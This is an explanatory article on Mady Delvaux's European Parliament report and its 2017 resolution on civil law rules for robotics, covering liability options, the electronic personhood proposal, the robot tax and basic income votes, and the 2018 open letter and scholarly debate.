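# Mady Delvaux and the European Parliament's 2017 proposal of electronic personhood for robots

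## Who Mady Delvaux is and how her robotics report reached a vote

Mady Delvaux, born in 1950 and also known as Mady Delvaux-Stehres, is a Luxembourg Socialist politician who sat in the European Parliament from 2014 to 2019. Abroad she is best known for her report on robots and the law, which led to a resolution that the Parliament adopted on 16 February 2017. In it, the Parliament asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose rules on who pays when a robot causes damage. It wanted the Commission to study several solutions, including a new legal status under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" liable for the harm they do.

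That suggestion drew worldwide attention, and in 2018 its opponents sent the Commission an open letter of protest. But the text covered far more than electronic persons, and it changed considerably before the vote, so it matters which version is quoted. Delvaux's draft report dates from 31 May 2016. The Parliament's legal affairs committee amended it, approved it on 12 January 2017 and tabled it on 27 January as the committee report. Three weeks later, after further cuts, the whole Parliament passed it as a resolution.

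### From Latin and Greek to robots

Delvaux had no technical training. She told the robot-law researcher Yueh-Hsuan Weng (2016), in *A European perspective on robot law*, that she studied classical literature and worked as a teacher until she entered politics in 1989. She was Luxembourg's minister of social security, transport and communications from 1994 to 1999, and its education minister from 2004 to 2013. Her robotics report, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, covers social security and education as well as civil law.

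Delvaux came to robotics late, through a workshop in autumn 2014, a few months after she entered the Parliament. "I didn't know anything about robots, and I don't like science fiction," she said in an interview for Robohub's *The Robot Economy* (2016), adding that she had started out a bit sceptical and that the work had made her friendlier to the technology. At the workshop she learned of RoboLaw, a Commission-funded research project to produce guidelines for regulating robotics. She told Weng that its results became the cornerstone of the Parliament's work, and that it would have been a shame not to react to them.

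She then lobbied her colleagues on the legal affairs committee, where she was a vice-chair, to take up the matter. On 20 January 2015 the committee set up a working group, chaired by Delvaux, on legal questions raised by robotics and artificial intelligence. Members from the committees on industry, the internal market and employment joined it. The group met monthly and invited outside experts. Sixteen months after the group was set up, Delvaux presented her draft as rapporteur, the member who writes a report and steers it to a vote. The draft covered only civil uses of robots, not weapons.

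### What the Parliament could ask for

The European Parliament votes on EU laws, but with few exceptions only the Commission can propose them. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the Parliament to request a proposal from the Commission by a majority of all its members, not just those present. The Commission may refuse, but it must give its reasons. If it agrees, its proposal still has to pass through the Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit. A resolution of this kind therefore has political force but creates no rights for accident victims and no duties for manufacturers.

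Delvaux's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016) sought a directive, a law that requires member states to bring their national rules into line with it. The report uses three legal ideas throughout.

Liability usually depends on fault. The victim must show that someone acted carelessly or meant harm, and that this caused the damage. Under strict liability, the victim need only prove the damage and its cause, and being careful is no defence. If a delivery robot learns a short cut from experience and knocks down a pedestrian while taking it, a court that requires fault must find someone who could have foreseen and prevented the manoeuvre. There may be no such person. Strict liability removes that requirement, but the law must still specify who pays.

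Legal personality is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Humans have it, and so do companies, which can own property, sign contracts and be sued in their own name. Having it does not imply consciousness or dignity, a point that people arguing over Delvaux's text missed more than once.

### The warning that the committee removed

Delvaux's first version made the boldest claims about the future of AI. In one of its recitals, the "whereas" clauses that give the reasons for a resolution, she wrote that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". Unless people prepared for this, she wrote, it could challenge humanity's capacity to control its own creation, and perhaps its capacity "to ensure the survival of the species".

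Most of this was gone by the end of the committee stage. Six other committees gave opinions on the draft, and Parltrack, a website that compiles the Parliament's records, lists 926 amendments on the file. One of them, dated 26 October 2016 and also reproduced by Parltrack, would have kept the reference to survival but moved the danger to "some future point" and made it depend on a lack of close monitoring. The version the committee tabled, Delvaux's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), drops human control, destiny, survival and the timescale of a few decades from the recital, and states only that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "in the long-term". The European Parliament kept that sentence unchanged in its final resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017).

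The same committee strengthened the draft's actual requests about the dangers of AI. Delvaux had asked for research programmes with a "short-term verification" of their results. The committee asked instead for research into the possible long-term risks and opportunities of AI. It also added a paragraph calling it essential to guarantee "that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". Both changes survived in the resolution. The committee seems to have objected more to the draft's alarmed tone than to the concern behind it. It cut Delvaux's optimistic line about "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term too.

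### Robots, taxes and a basic income

The most heated dispute before the vote was about jobs. Social security systems depend heavily on contributions tied to wages, so a company that replaces workers with machines may pay less into them. Delvaux wrote in the draft that robots might take over a large part of human work, and that this raised doubts about whether social security would remain viable "if the current basis of taxation is maintained".

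Delvaux proposed that companies report how much robotics and AI contributed to their results, for the purpose of taxation and social contributions. Under the annex to her draft, each company would disclose the number of smart robots it used, the social security contributions it saved by using them in place of people, and the share of its revenue that came from robotics and AI. She also wanted a general basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, to be "seriously considered", and invited all member states to do so.

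The draft contained no robot tax, though its reporting duty would have supplied the figures for one. Delvaux raised the idea in an October 2016 interview with Robohub, saying that if robots did destroy jobs, a tax on them might help pay for a basic income. "Industry is alarmed, but we should at least think about this," she said. She did not predict mass unemployment, but argued for being prepared in case it happened. In the same interview, she said that nobody really knew how robots would affect jobs, that they would make Europe more competitive, and that they might bring back industry that had moved abroad.

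In its report, the committee said that a tax on the work a robot performs, or a fee for using and maintaining one, "should be examined" as a way to fund support and retraining for people who lost their jobs. More optimistically, it added that employment had grown over two centuries of technical change and that robots might not automatically replace workers. The committee also kept basic income in the report, now as a possible subject for a broad public debate on employment, taxation and welfare.

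In July 2016 Delvaux expected the committee to vote in October. It approved the report on 12 January 2017, by 17 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions, according to MacSurfer's *Robot kill switches & legal status*, a reposted news story. The story also includes the tweet in which Delvaux announced the result and singled out the debate on tax and social systems and a possible basic income.

### The plenary debate

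The whole Parliament debated the report in Strasbourg on the evening of 15 February. The Hungarian edition of the verbatim record, the European Parliament's *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok* (2017), prints each speech in the speaker's own language. Delvaux opened in French by assuring Parliament that robots are not human beings, that nobody meant to treat them as such, and that she wanted to support European robotics, not hold it back. She repeated that studies disagreed about the effect on work, but said that the people she met were very anxious and that if work became scarce, everyone would need enough income for a decent life. She asked for a rational debate on a universal income and how to finance it, and hoped that nobody would stop that debate before it had begun.

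Several members objected to a robot tax or a basic income. Michał Boni, of the centre-right European People's Party (PPE), said that this was no time for new taxes and that programmes to help workers adapt were better than a basic income. Kaja Kallas, from the liberal group ALDE, warned that a robot tax would "simply kill innovation" and drive engineers elsewhere, leaving Europeans to use robots made by others. Jiří Pospíšil, also of the PPE, said that basic income had nothing to do with the civil law of robots and that its inclusion made it harder for him to support the report.

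On Delvaux's side, her fellow Socialist Virginie Rozière quoted Elon Musk, who had said two days earlier that some form of universal income would be necessary. Guillaume Balas, another Socialist, pointed out that the report contained no obligation to introduce one, only a request to think about it. Dario Tamburrano, an Italian member who had worked on the text, called it the most lucid he had read in the Parliament and hoped the next day's vote would not disfigure it.

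Legal personality divided the chamber along other lines. Objections came from liberals, conservatives, Greens and the far right, for varying reasons. Dita Charanzová of ALDE dismissed electronic persons as "pure science fiction". Gilles Lebreton, of the far-right group ENF, argued that the status would relieve manufacturers and users of all responsibility, to the delight of powerful lobbies. Pospíšil said that European law had managed for two thousand years with natural and legal persons, and that a new category needed a much longer discussion. Arne Gericke, from the conservative ECR group, likened the whole report to a pulp novel. The Socialist Evelyn Regner asked in response whether he had read it, saying that many companies have legal personality too and that the report plainly treated robots as machines. Gericke conceded that it was about robots, but said that gaps in some passages might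 allow a car to become a legal person and its maker to escape liability.

Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, thanked the members for a "crucial report" and listed EU laws that already applied to robots, including those on machinery and general product safety. He said the Commission was reviewing the rules on defective products and consulting on liability for autonomous systems, but needed more consultation and analysis before it could say whether new legislation was necessary. Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green, was surprised that the Commission was so reserved. He thought a human or a company had to be responsible for every decision a robot made, and that the law must leave no gap in liability.

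In her closing speech, Delvaux returned to legal personality for robots, which she called the question that causes anger. She insisted that the report asked the Commission to explore the implications of every legal solution under discussion, and did not say that robots should have legal personality. She had taken a similar position the previous summer, when she told Weng that an "e-personality" was an option for later, after rules for self-driving cars and drones. She found it astonishing that a parliament should refuse to debate ideas that scholars were already publishing in books.

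### The vote

Members voted separately on the two halves of paragraph 44 at the request of ALDE and the PPE, according to the Polish edition of the European Parliament's minutes, *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017). The first half asked the Commission to analyse how robots might affect employment and the finances of social security. The second called for a debate on new employment models, taxation and a possible basic income. Members also took a separate roll-call vote on the recital about a robot tax.

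The resolution does not include the tax recital, and the plenary rejected the basic income, as Digital Watch's *European Parliament votes against universal basic income* reported. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, the official summary in its Legislative Observatory, shows that the remaining provisions on employment covered closer monitoring of job trends and of the consequences for social security, and support for digital skills. It mentions no duty on companies to report their use of robots. The resolution kept the clause on electronic persons, which had caused at least as much indignation the evening before.

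Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* quotes Delvaux's tweet that she was disappointed by "the coalition of the right, which refuses an open debate". The minutes support her account of who forced the vote, and the deleted passage had asked for little more than a discussion of basic income. Her opponents could argue that the subject didn't belong in a report on civil law, but they kept passages on digital skills and job forecasts, which have no more to do with civil law than basic income does.

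Published counts of the final vote differ. Agence Europe reports 396 votes in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions, while the European Parliament's own Observatory reports 451 in favour, 138 against and 20 abstentions. The totals, 604 and 609, are too close for attendance figures to show which count is right. The difference matters mainly for judging how much unease there was, since Agence Europe's count has more than four times as many abstentions. Both counts exceed the 376 votes in favour that Article 225 required in the 751-seat Parliament.

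## Who pays when an autonomous robot causes harm: the liability options and electronic personhood

Electronic personhood is the last of six options in paragraph 59 of the resolution, and the Parliament asked the Commission only to study it. The other five are about insurance, compensation funds and a register. All six respond to the Parliament's concern, stated in its recitals on liability, that a robot that learns may do damage no human could have foreseen.

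### The gap in the law

The European Parliament defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world without external control or influence. It called this autonomy "purely technological", so the definition does not imply consciousness or will. The Parliament worried about robots that learn. Two identical robots sold on the same day may behave differently a year later because they have worked in different streets. Existing law did not make clear who was liable when a court could not trace the damage to a person able to foresee and avoid it.

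The EU's 1985 directive on defective products already imposed one form of strict liability. A producer pays for the damage a defective product causes, but the victim must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. A robot that learns dangerous behaviour in use may have worked properly when it left the factory. The Parliament concluded that the directive covered only manufacturing defects and would not be enough for robots that learn unpredictably from their own experience. This is a rather narrow reading, because the directive's test is whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect, and a court might well find that a robot able to learn dangerous behaviour fails it.

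The recitals are inconsistent about how large the gap in liability law is. According to one, the existing rules on defective products and harmful actions apply to damage caused by robots, but according to the next, the traditional rules "will not suffice" where a robot makes autonomous decisions. Delvaux wrote the second. The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), a compilation of the committee's first 132 amendments, shows that the first came from three members of the centre-right PPE. The committee kept both, and the plenary kept several liability recitals on which Parltrack lists separate votes.

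Suppose the delivery robot that learns a short cut knocks down a pedestrian, causing injuries that cost her 80,000 euros and breaking equipment she was carrying worth 20,000. Under a fault rule, she collects the full 100,000 if she can show carelessness, for instance that the operator ignored reports of near misses on that pavement. If nobody was careless, she collects nothing. The 1985 directive helps her only if she can prove a defect.

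### Strict liability or risk management

In her draft report, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, Delvaux (2016) initially proposed that the future law should apply strict liability "as a rule". The pedestrian would not have to prove carelessness, but she would still have to prove that the robot caused her damage, which can be difficult when the machine is complex. To make this easier, the resolution says that advanced robots should carry a "black box" that records their operations and the logic behind their decisions, and that investigators should have access to source code, input data and construction details after an accident.

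Before the committee voted, Delvaux herself proposed dropping strict liability as the rule. Parltrack's *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)* lists 19 amendments that she tabled to her own draft in October 2016. One replaced the rule with a request that the Commission evaluate in depth whether to apply strict liability or a "risk management approach". Another explained that this approach focuses on the person who is able, in certain circumstances, "to minimise risks and deal with negative impact", rather than on the person who acted negligently. Both ideas went into the resolution as paragraphs 53 and 55. The amendments show that Delvaux introduced risk management, but not that she preferred it.

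Delvaux may have been making a concession. Kaja Kallas, the liberal member who later attacked the robot tax in the plenary, proposed deleting strict liability from a recital where Delvaux had called it a possible starting point, and the final text omits it there. According to Parltrack's *Activities of Angel DZHAMBAZKI related to 2015/2103(INL)*, Dzhambazki, who followed the file for the conservative ECR group, wanted to delete the strict liability rule altogether and replace the request for a law with a request for an analysis. Three PPE members wanted to add a sentence recording the view of robotics researchers that it might be too early for any liability framework, but it was not kept.

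In the pedestrian's case, the party best able to manage the risk might be the operator, who decides where the robot may drive, or the manufacturer, who can correct every robot of that model with a software update. If the manufacturer were liable and the pedestrian did not have to prove carelessness, the manufacturer would have to pay her 100,000 euros. But the Parliament did not specify what a victim would have to prove under the risk management approach, or what should happen if two companies could each have reduced the risk.

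The two approaches are also compatible, because strict liability determines what the victim must prove and risk management determines who pays. A law could combine them by placing strict liability on whoever is best able to control the risk. Delvaux's draft came close to this by suggesting strict liability "based on who is best placed to insure". Presenting the two approaches as alternatives made the Commission's task less clear than it needed to be.

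The committee nearly reversed Delvaux's draft on how to divide responsibility once the liable parties are known. She had written that the more autonomous a robot was, "the lower other parties' responsibility should be", although a long "education" would increase the responsibility of its "teacher". In paragraph 56 of the resolution, greater autonomy and longer training both increase the responsibility of the "trainer". Under the draft, the humans around a highly autonomous robot would owe less, and the victim would need someone or something else to make up the difference. The resolution does not let those humans use the robot's autonomy as a reason to pay less.

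The new version is still hard to apply. The Parliament warned against confusing skills that come from training with those a robot acquires through its own learning. If the operator trained the delivery robot for six months and it then found the shortcut by itself, a court would have to decide whether the training or the robot's own learning caused the accident, which is close to the question strict liability was meant to avoid.

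### Insurance, funds and a register

The Parliament's first option was compulsory insurance, as for cars, so that victims could be compensated even if the person liable could not pay. It noted that car insurance covers human mistakes, and said that robot insurance should take account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible. The draft had suggested requiring producers to insure, but paragraph 59 names producers or owners and limits the duty to categories of robot for which it is "relevant and necessary". On the day of the committee vote, Delvaux said in the EU Reporter interview *Rise of the #robots* that insurance should be compulsory "at least for the big robots". Dzhambazki had tried to delete the word "compulsory", though his amendment still said that producers or owners "would be required" to take out insurance.

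If strict liability is combined with compulsory insurance, the pedestrian collects the full 100,000 euros, as long as the policy covers that much. This is the best of the options for her, and it does not require a new kind of legal person.

A robot that causes harm may be uninsured because its owner never bought insurance or let it lapse. The Parliament proposed a compensation fund for such cases but left open whether there would be one general fund for all smart autonomous robots or a separate one for each category. It also left open whether contributors would pay a single fee when the robot goes on the market or regular contributions throughout its life. A single fee is easier to collect, but someone must set it before anyone knows how the robots will behave. Regular contributions can rise with the number of accidents, though they depend on owners continuing to pay.

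The fund could also limit the liability of those who pay into it. Under the draft's paragraph 31(c), manufacturers, programmers, owners and users would have limited liability if the robot had a fund. Victims could claim for property damage only up to the amount in the fund, while claims for other damage would have no such limit. Suppose the delivery robot's fund holds 12,000 euros. The pedestrian would collect 12,000 of her 20,000 for the equipment and lose the other 8,000. She could still collect the full 80,000 for her injuries, for a total of 92,000, provided that whoever is liable for the injuries has the money or the insurance.

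The committee removed this explicit cap. In its version and in the resolution, contributors may benefit from limited liability if they pay into a fund, "as well as if they jointly take out insurance", but neither text gives a figure or formula for the limit. A cap on property claims remained possible, because the option two places later still refers to the limits of a fund's liability "in case of damage to property", and the Parliament's ban on restricting compensation, in paragraph 52, does not cover property damage.

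Under the public register option, each robot would have a registration number linking it to its fund, and anyone dealing with the robot could look up the kind of fund, its limits and the names of its contributors. A business about to sign a contract through a robot could check the register first and decline if the fund was too small. A pedestrian injured by a robot has no such choice, because she can use the register only after the accident, to find out whom to claim against.

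The committee added another option, which would have let consumers claim together against the manufacturers of malfunctioning intelligent machines. It appears in the committee report, which Delvaux tabled on 27 January 2017, but not in the resolution.

### What an electronic person would owe

In paragraph 59(f), Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving robots their own legal status "in the long run". At least the most advanced autonomous robots might then become electronic persons and owe compensation for any damage they caused. A pedestrian injured by a delivery robot could sue the robot itself and collect from whatever it owned, just as someone can sue a company, whose shareholders normally lose no more than they invested.

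The clause could also apply to contracts. The Parliament thought traditional rules did not fit machines that choose a business partner, negotiate terms and conclude an agreement. It suggested "possibly" applying electronic personality where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties. An electronic person could then be a party to the contract, with its own assets at stake if it broke the terms.

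An electronic person would need money to pay damages, and Delvaux's draft proposed a source. Its compensation fund would have covered uninsured accidents, and could also have received investments, donations and "payments made to smart autonomous robots for their services". A delivery robot's fees, for example, would have gone into the fund, and victims could have claimed against it. The draft also gave electronic persons "specific rights and obligations", which might have included a right to own what they earned.

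The committee cut the payments and the rights but kept the duty to pay for damage. Its cut to the fund clause left a sentence that makes little sense, in which the fund "would not only serve the purpose" of covering uninsured damage but no other purpose is given. These changes made the electronic person less alarming to anyone who feared rights for machines, but also a less reliable source of compensation, since the text no longer explains where a robot would get its money.

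Suppose the delivery robot is an electronic person with 30,000 euros, and the law allows the pedestrian to claim only against the robot. She collects 30,000 euros and bears the remaining 70,000 herself. If all the money goes towards her injuries, 50,000 euros of the injury damage remains unpaid. If it is divided in proportion to her losses, she receives 24,000 euros for the injuries and 6,000 for the equipment.

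Paragraph 52 is the obvious test for such a scheme. It says that, except for property damage, the future law must not restrict the type or extent of the damages a victim may recover "on the sole grounds that damage is caused by a non-human agent". Delvaux's first draft already included this protection. Read narrowly, the paragraph permits electronic personhood. The court would award the pedestrian the full 80,000 euros for her injuries, and she would receive less only because the debtor had run out of money, which also happens with humans and companies.

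But in this case the law would have chosen whom she could claim against. If a human courier had carelessly knocked her down, she could have claimed against the courier and usually against the employer. Here she may claim only against the robot. In practice that limits her recovery for injury because a robot caused it, which is the ground paragraph 52 excludes. This broader reading of the paragraph fits its purpose better.

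Electronic personhood looks better when compared with a fault rule. If nobody was careless, a fault rule gives the pedestrian nothing, while electronic personhood gives her 30,000 euros. She is worse off only if it replaces a claim against someone who could have paid more. The Parliament did not propose such a replacement. It listed options that a law could combine, so an electronic person might have to carry insurance or hold a minimum sum. With 100,000 euros of insurance, the robot would pay her in full. The manufacturer or owner could also pay her in full with the same policy, so electronic personhood would then need another justification, such as making it simpler to know whom to sue.

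### How the wording changed

The committee made nearly all the important changes to the liability section, and the plenary left them almost untouched.

| Subject | Draft report, May 2016 | Committee report, January 2017 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | Strict liability "as a rule" | Commission to evaluate strict liability or risk management | As in the committee report |
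| Electronic persons | "Specific rights and obligations", including paying for damage | Only "in the long run"; responsible for damage, with no mention of rights | As in the committee report |
| Human responsibility | Falls for other parties as the robot's autonomy grows | Must lie with a human "at least at the present stage" | As in the committee report |
| Payments to robots | May go into the compensation fund | Removed | Removed |
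| Collective consumer claims | Not mentioned | Listed as an option | Removed |

Paragraph 56 and the electronic-person clause conflict less than they seem to, because they apply at different stages. Under paragraph 56, a human must be responsible for now. Under the electronic-person clause, a robot might itself owe damages later, but only if the Commission's study supported it. Out-Law News, a legal news service, also described strict liability or risk management as coming before any electronic persons.

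Under the annex to the resolution, which sets out what the Parliament wanted in the directive, the insurance scheme and the fund "should" exist. Electronic persons do not appear there or in the annex to Delvaux's draft. From the beginning, then, personhood was something for the Commission to examine while it prepared a law, not part of the law that the Parliament requested.

### Why Delvaux raised it

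Delvaux's draft nevertheless gave the idea more urgency than its place in the list suggests. In May 2016 she wrote that autonomous robots were becoming less like simple tools, which made the ordinary liability rules insufficient and made it "more and more urgent" to settle whether robots should have a legal status. She asked whether they were natural persons, legal persons, animals, objects or something new. In the explanatory statement at the end of the draft, she called more calmly for clarity about responsibility for what robots do and "eventually" about their legal capacity or status, to give producers and consumers legal certainty. She did not argue that robots deserved protection for their own sake.

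That summer she was more concerned with machines already nearing the market. She told Weng in an interview that the Vienna Convention on road traffic was incompatible with any higher form of automation, and that the law had to change before manufacturers could test self-driving cars on public roads. In the same interview, she placed an "e-personality" after the rules for cars and drones.

Her October amendments went in the same direction. She deleted the sentence calling legal status urgent, but kept the one on how a machine could be "partly or entirely" responsible for what it did. She also added to the electronic-person clause a call to update the law once it became possible to build robots more autonomous than anyone could reasonably predict at the time. The committee eventually chose a recital much closer to one by Therese Comodini Cachia and Tadeusz Zwiefka of the PPE. In it, the committee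 asks whether the ordinary rules are sufficient and seeks clarity about the liability of the "various actors" involved, but doesn't mention machines being responsible.

Other members' amendments show that they were divided over Delvaux's proposals. Gilles Lebreton of the far-right ENF wanted to delete the recitals on legal status and specify which humans were responsible, the position he later took in the plenary. But Kallas was willing to consider a new legal category for "fully autonomous robots", and Max Andersson, a Green, wanted contract rules for robots "acting as contracting parties". Dzhambazki tried to delete the compensation fund, the limits on liability and the register, but proposed no change to the electronic-person clause. Under his amendments, the Commission would still have had to study making robots liable for damages, but not the fund that might pay them.

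In the EU Reporter interview in January 2017, Delvaux described robots as physical machines with sensors and connections that let them gather data, and insisted that they "are not human and will never be". Companies are not human either, but they have legal personality. The Parliament had also become more cautious about timing. It asked for a law covering developments foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, and left electronic persons for "the long run".

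## The open letter and the scholarly debate over electronic personhood

In 2016 the legal affairs committee itself commissioned one of the earliest detailed criticisms of electronic personhood, a study of Delvaux's draft. Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote the study. Eighteen months after finishing it, she launched the open letter against a legal status for robots.

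### The study of 2016

In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, Nevejans (2016) welcomed much of the draft, including its plan for a liability regime suited to autonomous robots, but rejected the electronic person, which she called "an error". Her manuscript dates from October 2016, three months before the committee voted.

Nevejans's main argument starts from the fact that a company, though a legal person, can act only through the humans who represent it. If a human also represented the electronic person, lawmakers would have built an elaborate mechanism that leads back to that human. If nobody did, the robot itself would have to take part in legal life, which she thought impossible for a machine without consciousness or a will of its own, certainly within the 10 to 15 years the draft considered.

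The first half of the dilemma is weaker than Nevejans thought. Companies also have humans behind them, yet their separate legal personhood is useful because it keeps their assets apart from their owners' and gives creditors one party to sue. Electronic personhood might do the same. But supporters would have to show what it adds to simpler schemes, and Nevejans argued that insurance, perhaps combined with a fund, would compensate victims far more effectively.

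She also asked which rights an electronic person would have, and whether a farm robot could demand leave or a care robot could demand a salary before looking after an elderly person. If so, she wrote, nobody would have a reason to buy one. Delvaux had not proposed leave or salaries for robots, but her draft did mention unspecified rights and payments to robots, so the question was fair in 2016.

Nevejans's last objection was symbolic. She feared that granting personhood to something neither alive nor conscious would blur the line between human and machine and demote humankind "to the rank of a machine". Her objection applies even to a status without rights. But it is hard to test, and companies have long been legal persons without obviously lowering the standing of humans.

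### The letter and its signatories

Nevejans started her campaign in early 2018, while the Commission was preparing its first strategy on AI and robotics. In *AI and Robotics*, a call for signatures, Nevejans (2018) warned colleagues that the strategy "could include a legal personality for autonomous robots". She wrote that she had modelled her letter on one of Elon Musk's.

Accounts of the open letter's date differ slightly. *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), on Utrecht University's RENFORCE Blog, dates it to March, while TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) gives 5 April. On 11 April, Delcker's Politico story *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’* (2018) counted 156 signatories from 14 European countries. They included computer scientists, law professors and chief executives. The number had reached 162 by 13 April, according to Hansens's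 Agence Europe report *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, and 257 by 8 June, according to the RENFORCE Blog.

The signatories included Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield; Raja Chatila, a former president of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society; and Sanja Dogramadzi of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Another signatory, who wrote the Utrecht post, attended a seminar on the subject in May and signed after concluding that the Parliament should have drafted paragraph 59(f) more cautiously and after more thorough study.

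### What the signatories argued

In the full letter, translated in UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, the signatories call for European rules on robotics and AI that protect users and third parties. Delcker therefore goes too far in reporting that they considered existing civil law sufficient.

They had a technical objection and a legal one. The technical one was that lawmakers, influenced by science fiction and sensational press releases, had overestimated even the most advanced robots and wrongly assumed that liability for the damage would be impossible to prove. The Parliament had come close to assuming this in one recital, which stated that the traditional rules would not make it possible to identify the party responsible where a robot takes autonomous decisions. Two speakers at the Utrecht seminar, Roeland de Bruijn and Madeleine de Cock Buning, thought that people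 could still trace the human involvement. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist who had no part in the letter, told Gizmodo that unpredictable behaviour was not a new problem either, since cats also make autonomous decisions and nobody holds them legally responsible.

This is a good reply to the recital, but it hardly addresses paragraph 59(f), which concerns a status "in the long run". What robots could do in 2018 is weak evidence about the long run. The critics had more reason to worry about how many robots the clause might cover. It starts with "at least" the most sophisticated ones and could extend to other cases where robots make autonomous decisions. The French wording that Lexing (2018) quotes is broader still and would allow any robot ("tout robot") that takes such decisions to count as an electronic person.

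The legal objection was that a robot's status could not follow any of three existing models.

The signatories argued that if a robot's legal status were modelled on that of a natural person, the robot would have human rights, such as the rights to dignity, integrity, remuneration and citizenship, and that these would conflict with the human rights of people. But the Parliament had not proposed this model. The resolution mentions no rights for electronic persons, and Delvaux had not asked for human rights for them even in her draft. James Hughes, a sociologist at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, told Gizmodo that the argument was circular, because it amounts to claiming that giving a robot human rights would violate human rights. He added that if the signatories only meant that the rights of robots might conflict with those of humans, the same is true of all rights.

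Delvaux and other supporters did have the company in mind as a model, so here the signatories came closest to addressing the actual proposal. They objected that a company acts through the people who run it, and a robot has no such people. Yet a law could require every electronic person to have a human representative. Delvaux told Delcker that a robot would remain a machine with a human backing it. That answers the signatories' objection, but it again raises Nevejans's question of what the extra legal person is for.

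The last model was the trust, an arrangement in English law under which a trustee manages property for someone else's benefit. The signatories considered it too complex, and pointed out that it would still need a human trustee and would not settle who is liable. The Parliament had not mentioned trusts, although its compensation fund is loosely similar. The objection about needing a human trustee is odd, because the signatories had rejected the company model on the ground that a robot has no human behind it.

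All three objections also assume that a new status must copy an existing one. The Parliament, however, had asked whether robots needed a new category "with its own specific features and implications". The Utrecht post, though written by a signatory, acknowledges this limitation by summarising the claim as holding "at least insofar as we rely on existing legal personality models".

### Would manufacturers escape responsibility?

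Nevejans and Sharkey raised a more practical objection in the press. "By adopting legal personhood, we are going to erase the responsibility of manufacturers," Nevejans told Delcker. Sharkey called the Parliament's position "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility".

The danger is real if the robot is the only party a victim can sue, as in the earlier example of the pedestrian who suffers 100,000 euros of damage and finds only 30,000 in the robot's account. This arrangement also gives manufacturers less reason to prevent accidents. Suppose each delivery robot has a one in a hundred chance of causing such an accident, and a 500-euro sensor would prevent it. A manufacturer liable for all the damage saves an average of 1,000 euros per robot by fitting the sensor. If it can lose only the 30,000 euros it put into the robot's account, it saves 300, which is less than the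 sensor costs. Darling made the same point to Gizmodo, saying that personhood "sets the wrong incentives for manufacturers".

In Leaders League's interview *There is no way a robot should be treated like a human* (2018), Delvaux acknowledged that consumer associations and experts feared companies would no longer be accountable for their products and might take bigger risks. But paragraph 59(f) does not release anyone from liability. Paragraph 59(c), the clause on funds and joint insurance, offers manufacturers limited liability, and it does not require electronic personhood. The signatories did not mention that clause, though it was a better target for critics worried about manufacturers escaping liability.

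Sharkey's claim about motives has less support. Delcker reports that "some manufacturers and their affiliates" favoured the change, but does not name them. Germany's machine builders opposed it from the start. Patrick Schwarzkopf of their association, the VDMA, said in June 2016 that electronic persons might come in 50 years but not in 10. He also said the scheme would be very bureaucratic and would stunt the development of robotics (Fortune, 2016).

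### Delvaux's reply

Delvaux answered in a press release on 13 April 2018. As Hansens reports, she said the Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study the implications of a legal status. She said the experts had read only part of her report, which surprised her because some of them had contributed to the work behind it. She added that she personally preferred to hold liable whoever was best placed to prevent the risk.

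The text of the resolution supports her. Parliament begins paragraph 59 by asking the Commission "to explore, analyse and consider the implications of all possible legal solutions". Both the open letter and Nevejans's call for signatures omit these words when quoting clause (f), which makes a subject for study read like a demand. In her call, Nevejans also described the resolution as "proposing the adoption of the legal personality of robots".

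It was less fair to suggest that the critics did not know the report, since Nevejans had written the committee's own study of it. But she had studied the draft, in which Delvaux still called the question of robots' legal status urgent, though she did not demand that they be given one. The 2018 letter repeats several of Nevejans's objections to the draft as if the text had not changed.

Delvaux's comments in Politico are also easy to misread. She told Delcker she was "more and more convinced" that existing law on liability and self-learning machines was inadequate. But she was unsure about legal personality itself, and allowed that the Parliament might eventually decide it was "not a good idea". She said her main aim had been to start a public debate.

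### The scholars' arguments

The strongest academic case against electronic persons accepts a premise that the letter's signatories did not share, that a legal system can make almost anything a person, as New Zealand did with the Whanganui River. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson made this case in a 2017 paper with two law professors, Mihailis Diamantis of Iowa and Tom Grant of Cambridge, whom she credits with most of the influence on it (*How do we hold AI itself accountable?*, 2018). They also stress that legal personality is divisible, so a law could give robots some rights and duties and withhold others. On this view, a robot could owe damages without having a right to dignity, and the letter's argument from human rights fails.

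They judge the change by whether it would benefit the people the law already protects. They doubt that it would, because an electronic person might owe compensation and have no money, or have money that nobody could make it pay. They see no moral obligation towards robots that would outweigh these risks. This argument is better than the letter's because it applies to exactly the status the Parliament described, but it is an argument about practical risks. Requiring a robot to carry enough insurance, with a human answerable for keeping up the policy, would avoid much of the problem.

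Ugo Pagallo, a legal theorist in Turin, takes a middle position. He would rule out full personhood for the foreseeable future but consider new forms of legal agency for robots in contracts and business. One precedent is Roman slavery. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) observes that some arguments for AI personality draw on this history, and refers to Pagallo's work. A Roman slave was property, not a person, but could trade with a sum the master set aside, called the peculium, and creditors could generally claim only up to that amount. A robot could negotiate on similar terms. This arrangement suits a business partner who can check the sum before signing, but it does little for a pedestrian who never chose to deal with the robot.

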